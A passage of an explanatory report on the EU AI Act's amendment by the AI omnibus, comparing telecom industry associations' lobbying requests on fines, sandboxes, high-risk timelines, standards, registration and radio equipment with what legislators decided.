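The associations proposed adding AI risks to companies' existing procedures under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a possible alternative to a separate system. At a minimum, they wanted the two laws to be consistent. The Act has its own risk-management rules, but since the omnibus, a deployer that must assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights can include or refer to relevant parts of its data-protection assessment. This is of little use for AI in telecom networks, because Article 27 exempts critical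 infrastructure systems from the fundamental rights assessment.

### Authorities, fines and sandboxes

ETNO and the GSMA wanted authorities to demand proof of compliance only if they had well-founded concerns. Both groups also asked for a time limit on storing training data, based on how often a company retrains its system, because the volumes can be extremely large.

Article 18 requires providers to keep certain documents for ten years, but the training data themselves are not among them. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the data sets used to develop high-risk systems, as far as they need it for their work. They can obtain source code only after a reasoned request, and only if other checks have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. The law limits access, but it does not require authorities to suspect a problem before every request. One argument against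 requiring suspicion is that authorities may need to see the data to discover a problem.

The associations also called the proposed fines high and wanted a very clear definition of high-risk systems in return. The legislators lowered the maximum fine for breaching most duties from €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover to €15 million or 3%. They raised the maximum for banned practices from €30 million or 6% to €35 million or 7%. The uncertainty over network AI, such as automatic rerouting, suggests that operators did not get all the clarity they wanted.

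Regulatory sandboxes let companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision before selling it. The 2021 proposal contained rules for them but did not require member states to set any up. The associations wanted every state to include sandboxes in its national AI strategy.

The final Article 57 goes further and requires each member state to have at least one sandbox, either its own or shared with other states. The AI omnibus moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) describes their aims as greater legal certainty and the sharing of good practice. It also cites a World Bank warning, based on experience with financial technology, that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

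The omnibus also allows the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox for systems it supervises. Those systems generally don't include critical infrastructure AI, so an operator testing a high-risk network system would normally have to use a national scheme.

Finally, the associations asked for businesses, researchers and consumers to have seats on the European AI Board, which coordinates how national authorities apply the Act. The legislators partly met this request. They reserved the Board's seats for member states, but Article 67 set up an advisory forum in which industry, academia and civil society give the Board and the Commission technical advice.

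### General-purpose AI and the June 2023 letter

ETNO took no position on general-purpose AI models in its 2020 paper, the joint paper of November 2021 or the 2023 reply to BEREC. It came closest in 2021, when it joined other associations in asking that developers clearly mark the source of any pre-trained model they use. The associations were discussing data documentation for high-risk systems, and did not address what duties the model's original developer should have. The unavailable 2022 update may contain a position, since the Council was discussing general-purpose AI that year.

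In June 2023, executives of Deutsche Telekom and Orange, both ETNO members, signed an open letter from European business leaders criticising Parliament's version of the Act. The signatories objected especially to its rules on foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose AI models. They warned that the costs and liability risks would damage Europe's competitiveness. ETNO did not issue the letter, and it is not evidence that the association's members had agreed on a position.

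## When should the high-risk rules start, and what should be simplified?

ETNO and the GSMA first asked for more preparation time in November 2021, before the AI Act's application date was known. They feared that national authorities would assess risks differently, so they wanted official guidelines on the requirements three years before the law entered into force. They also noted that conformity assessment had no agreed benchmarks, and asked for a transition period until standards provided them.

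The three-year request was hard to meet. Guidelines can hardly be final before the law they explain, so the law could not have entered into force until about three years after it was finished. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems came less than three months before the Annex III rules were due to apply.

### Late standards

In October 2025 the Annex III rules were due to apply in about ten months, and the harmonised standards were not finished. Connect Europe and the GSMA expected many of the standards to be late and incompatible with existing international ones. They argued that companies can only start their internal compliance work once the standards are complete, and asked the Commission to postpone the high-risk rules by one year. They also wanted the new standards to be compatible with those companies already use, such as ISO 9001 on quality management.

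The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC confirmed the delay that same month. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), their technical boards agreed on exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the responsible committee considered these shortcuts a danger to consensus.

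Even the accelerated timetable for the standards ran past the original start date of 2 August 2026. The associations' request for a one-year delay looked modest by comparison, since it would have moved the Annex III rules to August 2027, seven to ten months after the standards were due.

### The Commission's proposal and the December reply

In its proposal of 19 November 2025, the Commission tied the start of the high-risk rules to a decision it would issue confirming that standards and other support were available. The Annex III rules would apply six months after that decision and the Annex I rules twelve months after it. If the decision came too late or not at all, the rules would still apply on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

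The associations welcomed the delay, but in December Connect Europe and the GSMA said six months was too little time to prepare. The proposal did not guarantee six months, because if the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2027 that the standards were ready, companies would have had two months before the final date.

The associations made three requests:

- The high-risk rules should start one year after the standards and guidelines are in place.
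- Annex I and Annex III should have the same cut-off date, August 2028.
- Legislators should handle the dates separately from the rest of the omnibus, so that disputes over other provisions could not hold them up.

The first two requests could conflict. If the standards arrived in January 2028, a full year of preparation would end five months after the cut-off date. The associations did not say which request should take priority.

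Other industry groups also wanted a separate vote. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) complains that an "adopt now or lose the delay" dynamic left too little time to debate the substance. In 2025 the EU had already used a separate law to postpone some sustainability reporting rules, and Parliament approved it within about five weeks of the Commission's proposal.

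### What the legislators decided

Parliament and the Council kept the dates in the main package. The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March and its final position on 16 June. According to a briefing on the legal news site Mondaq, the two institutions had been expected to agree in late April but were still divided over Annex I. The Council gave its approval on 29 June.

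The associations' worry about timing was justified. The AI omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for Annex III. The legislators had shortened the EU's default twenty-day waiting period because of the urgency. Otherwise, the omnibus would have entered into force on 13 August, and the high-risk rules would have applied for eleven days before the delay took effect.

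| | Annex III (uses) | Annex I (products) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act of 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Associations, October 2025 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Commission, November 2025 | Six months after its decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after its decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Associations, December 2025 | One year after standards, cut-off August 2028 | One year after standards, cut-off August 2028 |
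| AI omnibus, July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Annex III rules were delayed by 16 months, four more than the associations requested in October and eight fewer than they requested in December. The Annex I rules were delayed by 12 months, to the date the associations wanted, but the Commission had already proposed that date as the latest possible start.

The two annexes still have different dates, although the gap shrank from twelve months to eight. The European Union justifies the difference in recital 40 of the omnibus by pointing out that the original Act also had one.

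The legislators also dropped the link to the standards. Under Recital 40, the Commission is to make sure that support is available in time, but the rules will start on the fixed dates even if it is not. The associations wanted companies to know when the rules begin and to have a full year with finished standards, but the law guarantees only the start dates.

Some duties kept their original start dates. The law firm Cooley notes that the transparency rules for chatbots have applied since 2 August 2026, so a telecom operator that uses a new chatbot for customer service must already comply with them.

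### The case against the delay

In July 2025, months before the Commission proposed the delay, 43 organisations asked it not to postpone or reopen the Act. They were especially worried about a "stop the clock" mechanism, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and BEUC represents consumer organisations. Groups including La Quadrature du Net and the Panoptykon Foundation later signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, another appeal to safeguard the Act.

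The main argument against the delay is that people affected by high-risk systems, such as rejected job applicants, must wait another 16 months for the Act's requirements on data quality, logging and human oversight. Data protection and discrimination law already give them some protection.

The delay will also have effects after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers every system of the same type and model. A vendor that sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged tool for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The delay gives companies 16 more months to bring systems to market under this exemption.

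The one exception is for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exception would cover software that ranks emergency calls for a public ambulance service, but not a safety component that a private telecom operator uses in its own network.

Critics can also question whether companies need to wait for standards. The legal requirements have been public since 2024, and following harmonised standards is voluntary. A company can list its AI systems, work out which are high-risk and improve its data and logging before the standards are final. Despite the new dates, Cooley tells companies not to "stand down on compliance planning".

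The industry replies that companies that start before the standards are final may have to do the work twice, and that they risk a fine if an authority later disagrees with their interpretation. The legislators largely accepted this argument. In recital 40 they wrote that missing standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities, could raise costs significantly and jeopardise the start of the rules.

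DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) puts the cost of complying with the Act, for a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system, at up to €319,000 initially and €150,000 a year after that, based on the Commission's analysis. These figures are a poor guide to the costs of large telecom operators. A delay would also postpone most of the compliance costs rather than remove them.

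The argument about standards is strongest for providers, who must prove that their systems meet the requirements. Deployers' duties depend less on technical standards, but the omnibus delays them too. One reason to delay them is that deployers need the instructions that providers must supply under the same rules.

### Where the standards stand

At a meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, the same week as the omnibus proposal, the Commission pressed the standards committee to deliver the "long-overdue" standards urgently, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. Several standards were moving forward, but some were much further along than others.

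The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2026 as the expected year for the first harmonised standards. After CEN and CENELEC publish them, the Commission has to check that they reflect the Act and then list them in the Official Journal. A company that follows the standards gets a presumption of compliance only after this listing.

The associations would get their full year before the Annex III rules apply only if the standards and guidelines were in place by 2 December 2026. CEN and CENELEC aim to publish the standards by the end of that month. If they publish on the last day, companies will have eleven months, minus the time the Commission takes for its review. The associations did not specify whether their year should start when the standards are published or when they are listed in the Official Journal.

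Some guidance will come even later. The omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to explain how providers should monitor systems after sale, three months before the Annex III rules start. The Annex I schedule leaves more time, with guidelines on combining the AI Act with existing product laws due by 1 August 2027, a year before the Annex I rules apply.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and the product laws, so that companies can follow one set for both. This is close to the associations' October request for coherent standards, but it gives more work to standards bodies that are already late.

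### Literacy, registration and biometrics

The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems properly. In December 2025 the associations welcomed the Commission's plan to change this requirement. Under the final Article 4, companies must "take measures to support" literacy but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a specific level. An operator must still support the engineers who work with its network AI, but has more freedom to decide how.

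The associations had less success with registration. The legislators kept the requirement for Annex III systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, and Recital 22 calls it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

The legislators did shorten the form. Providers no longer have to enter a summary of why the system is not high-risk or list the member states where it is available. The public can therefore see which exemption a provider has used, but not the provider's reasoning. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

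In October 2025 the associations also asked for clearer definitions of biometric and emotion-related AI, especially for general-purpose AI. The definitions could matter to an operator whose call-centre software analyses customers' voices. The omnibus leaves them unchanged, and the associations did not repeat the request in December.

### Radio equipment and Annex I

Telecom networks contain a lot of radio equipment, which must comply with the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, one of the product laws in Annex I. An AI safety component in a mobile base station can therefore be high-risk if the directive requires an outside assessment. In October 2025, the associations asked that AI used for cybersecurity in such equipment generally not count as high-risk. If the Act could not make this clear, they wanted the Commission to do so in its guidelines.

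The omnibus contains no exclusion for cybersecurity components in radio equipment, but a new paragraph, Article 6(1c), may often have the same effect. It provides that AI is not high-risk under Annex I if the product containing it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, in particular risks concerning radio spectrum or electromagnetic interference. For example, a base station's cybersecurity software is not high-risk under this route if the station needs an outside assessment only because it might interfere with other radio signals.

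Article 6(1c) does not mention assessments required solely for cybersecurity. They probably qualify too, because "in particular" suggests the two risks are only examples. If the equipment also needs an outside assessment for safety, the answer depends on the new definition of a safety component. Most cybersecurity software would not meet that definition unless a failure would endanger people.

Other industry groups wanted a bigger change to Annex I. For products in Section A of the annex, including radio equipment, companies must follow the AI Act's high-risk rules alongside the product law. For products in Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU writes corresponding AI requirements into the product law instead. In March 2026, DigitalEurope and its co-signatories asked to move products that already had their own safety rules from Section A to Section B. Parliament supported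 such a move, but in the final text only machinery moved.

Radio equipment makers may still be exempted from some AI Act requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where companies can skip requirements because a product law in Section A already offers equivalent protection. Connect Europe and the GSMA had asked for consistency between the two sets of rules, but they did not ask to move radio equipment to Section B in their October and December papers.

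### Two statements that Connect Europe did not sign

Agence Europe's *Europe’s digital industry calls for greater flexibility in revision of AI Act* attributes the March 2026 statement to 45 associations from the digital and telecom sectors, but the published version lists 48. The list does not include Connect Europe, the GSMA or the name ETNO. Some signatories, such as Germany's Bitkom and Spain's Ametic, represent telecom companies in their countries, which may explain the reference to the telecom sector.

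Connect Europe and the GSMA are also not among the 15 signatories of BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 10 April. The signatories, including several associations of software and internet companies, called for a quick agreement and welcomed the fixed dates. They also asked the legislators to drop the registration requirement for systems judged not high-risk, as Connect Europe and the GSMA had wanted in December.

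Connect Europe did not sign either statement, so neither is evidence of its position, even where the requests overlap with its own. Not signing does not show that it disagreed with them.

### The wider complaint about telecom rules

Reacting to the Commission's proposals on 19 November 2025, Connect Europe and the GSMA complained that operators face 28 regulations and 34 obligations, "of which almost half overlap". The numbers come from *A Simplification Agenda for European Telecoms* (Cafforio, Pankert and colleagues, 2025), a study that Connect Europe commissioned from the consultancy Arthur D. Little and supplied some of the material for. The study covers the rules that affect customers from the first advertisement to the end of a contract.

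They counted 19 general laws, such as the GDPR, and 9 sets of sector-specific rules. The nine include a group of guidelines from telecom regulators and a law on the digital resilience of financial companies, which can affect operators that supply banks.

The consultants then sorted the duties into 34 groups: 13 that apply before a customer signs up, 11 during the contract, 6 when the customer leaves and 4 on security and AI. The total depends on how the duties are grouped, and each group can contain many duties. "Rules on incidents", for example, covers both security incidents and data breaches.

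Connect Europe's *Report reveals the complexity of EU telecom rules, proposes positive simplification agenda* (2025) reports at least 12 overlapping obligations out of 34, or about 35%. The study's own figures are therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that almost half of the obligations overlap.

The AI Act is not one of the 28 laws. One of the 34 groups concerns AI in dealings with customers, but none of the nine areas the consultants singled out for reform is about AI. The count may support the general complaint that telecom rules are complicated, but it does not measure how much the high-risk rules would cost operators.

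The associations gave more weight to the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on the confidentiality of communications, than to the AI Act. In their October 2025 paper they put the directive first and the AI Act last. In November they called the directive the clearest example of overlapping rules and regretted that the Commission's package dealt only with its cookie provisions.

They objected mainly to Articles 6 and 9 of the ePrivacy Directive, which restrict how operators use traffic and location data. They argued that competing digital services do not face the same limits, and that the rules hold back fraud prevention and complicate using operators' data for AI. They wanted the directive repealed, but with the confidentiality of communications kept in a law that applies to all companies.

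They also wanted the GDPR to recognise AI training, with safeguards, as a legitimate interest, which would give companies a clearer legal basis for training on personal data. The AI omnibus does neither. The European Commission has since proposed a Digital Networks Act, which would amend but not repeal the ePrivacy Directive.
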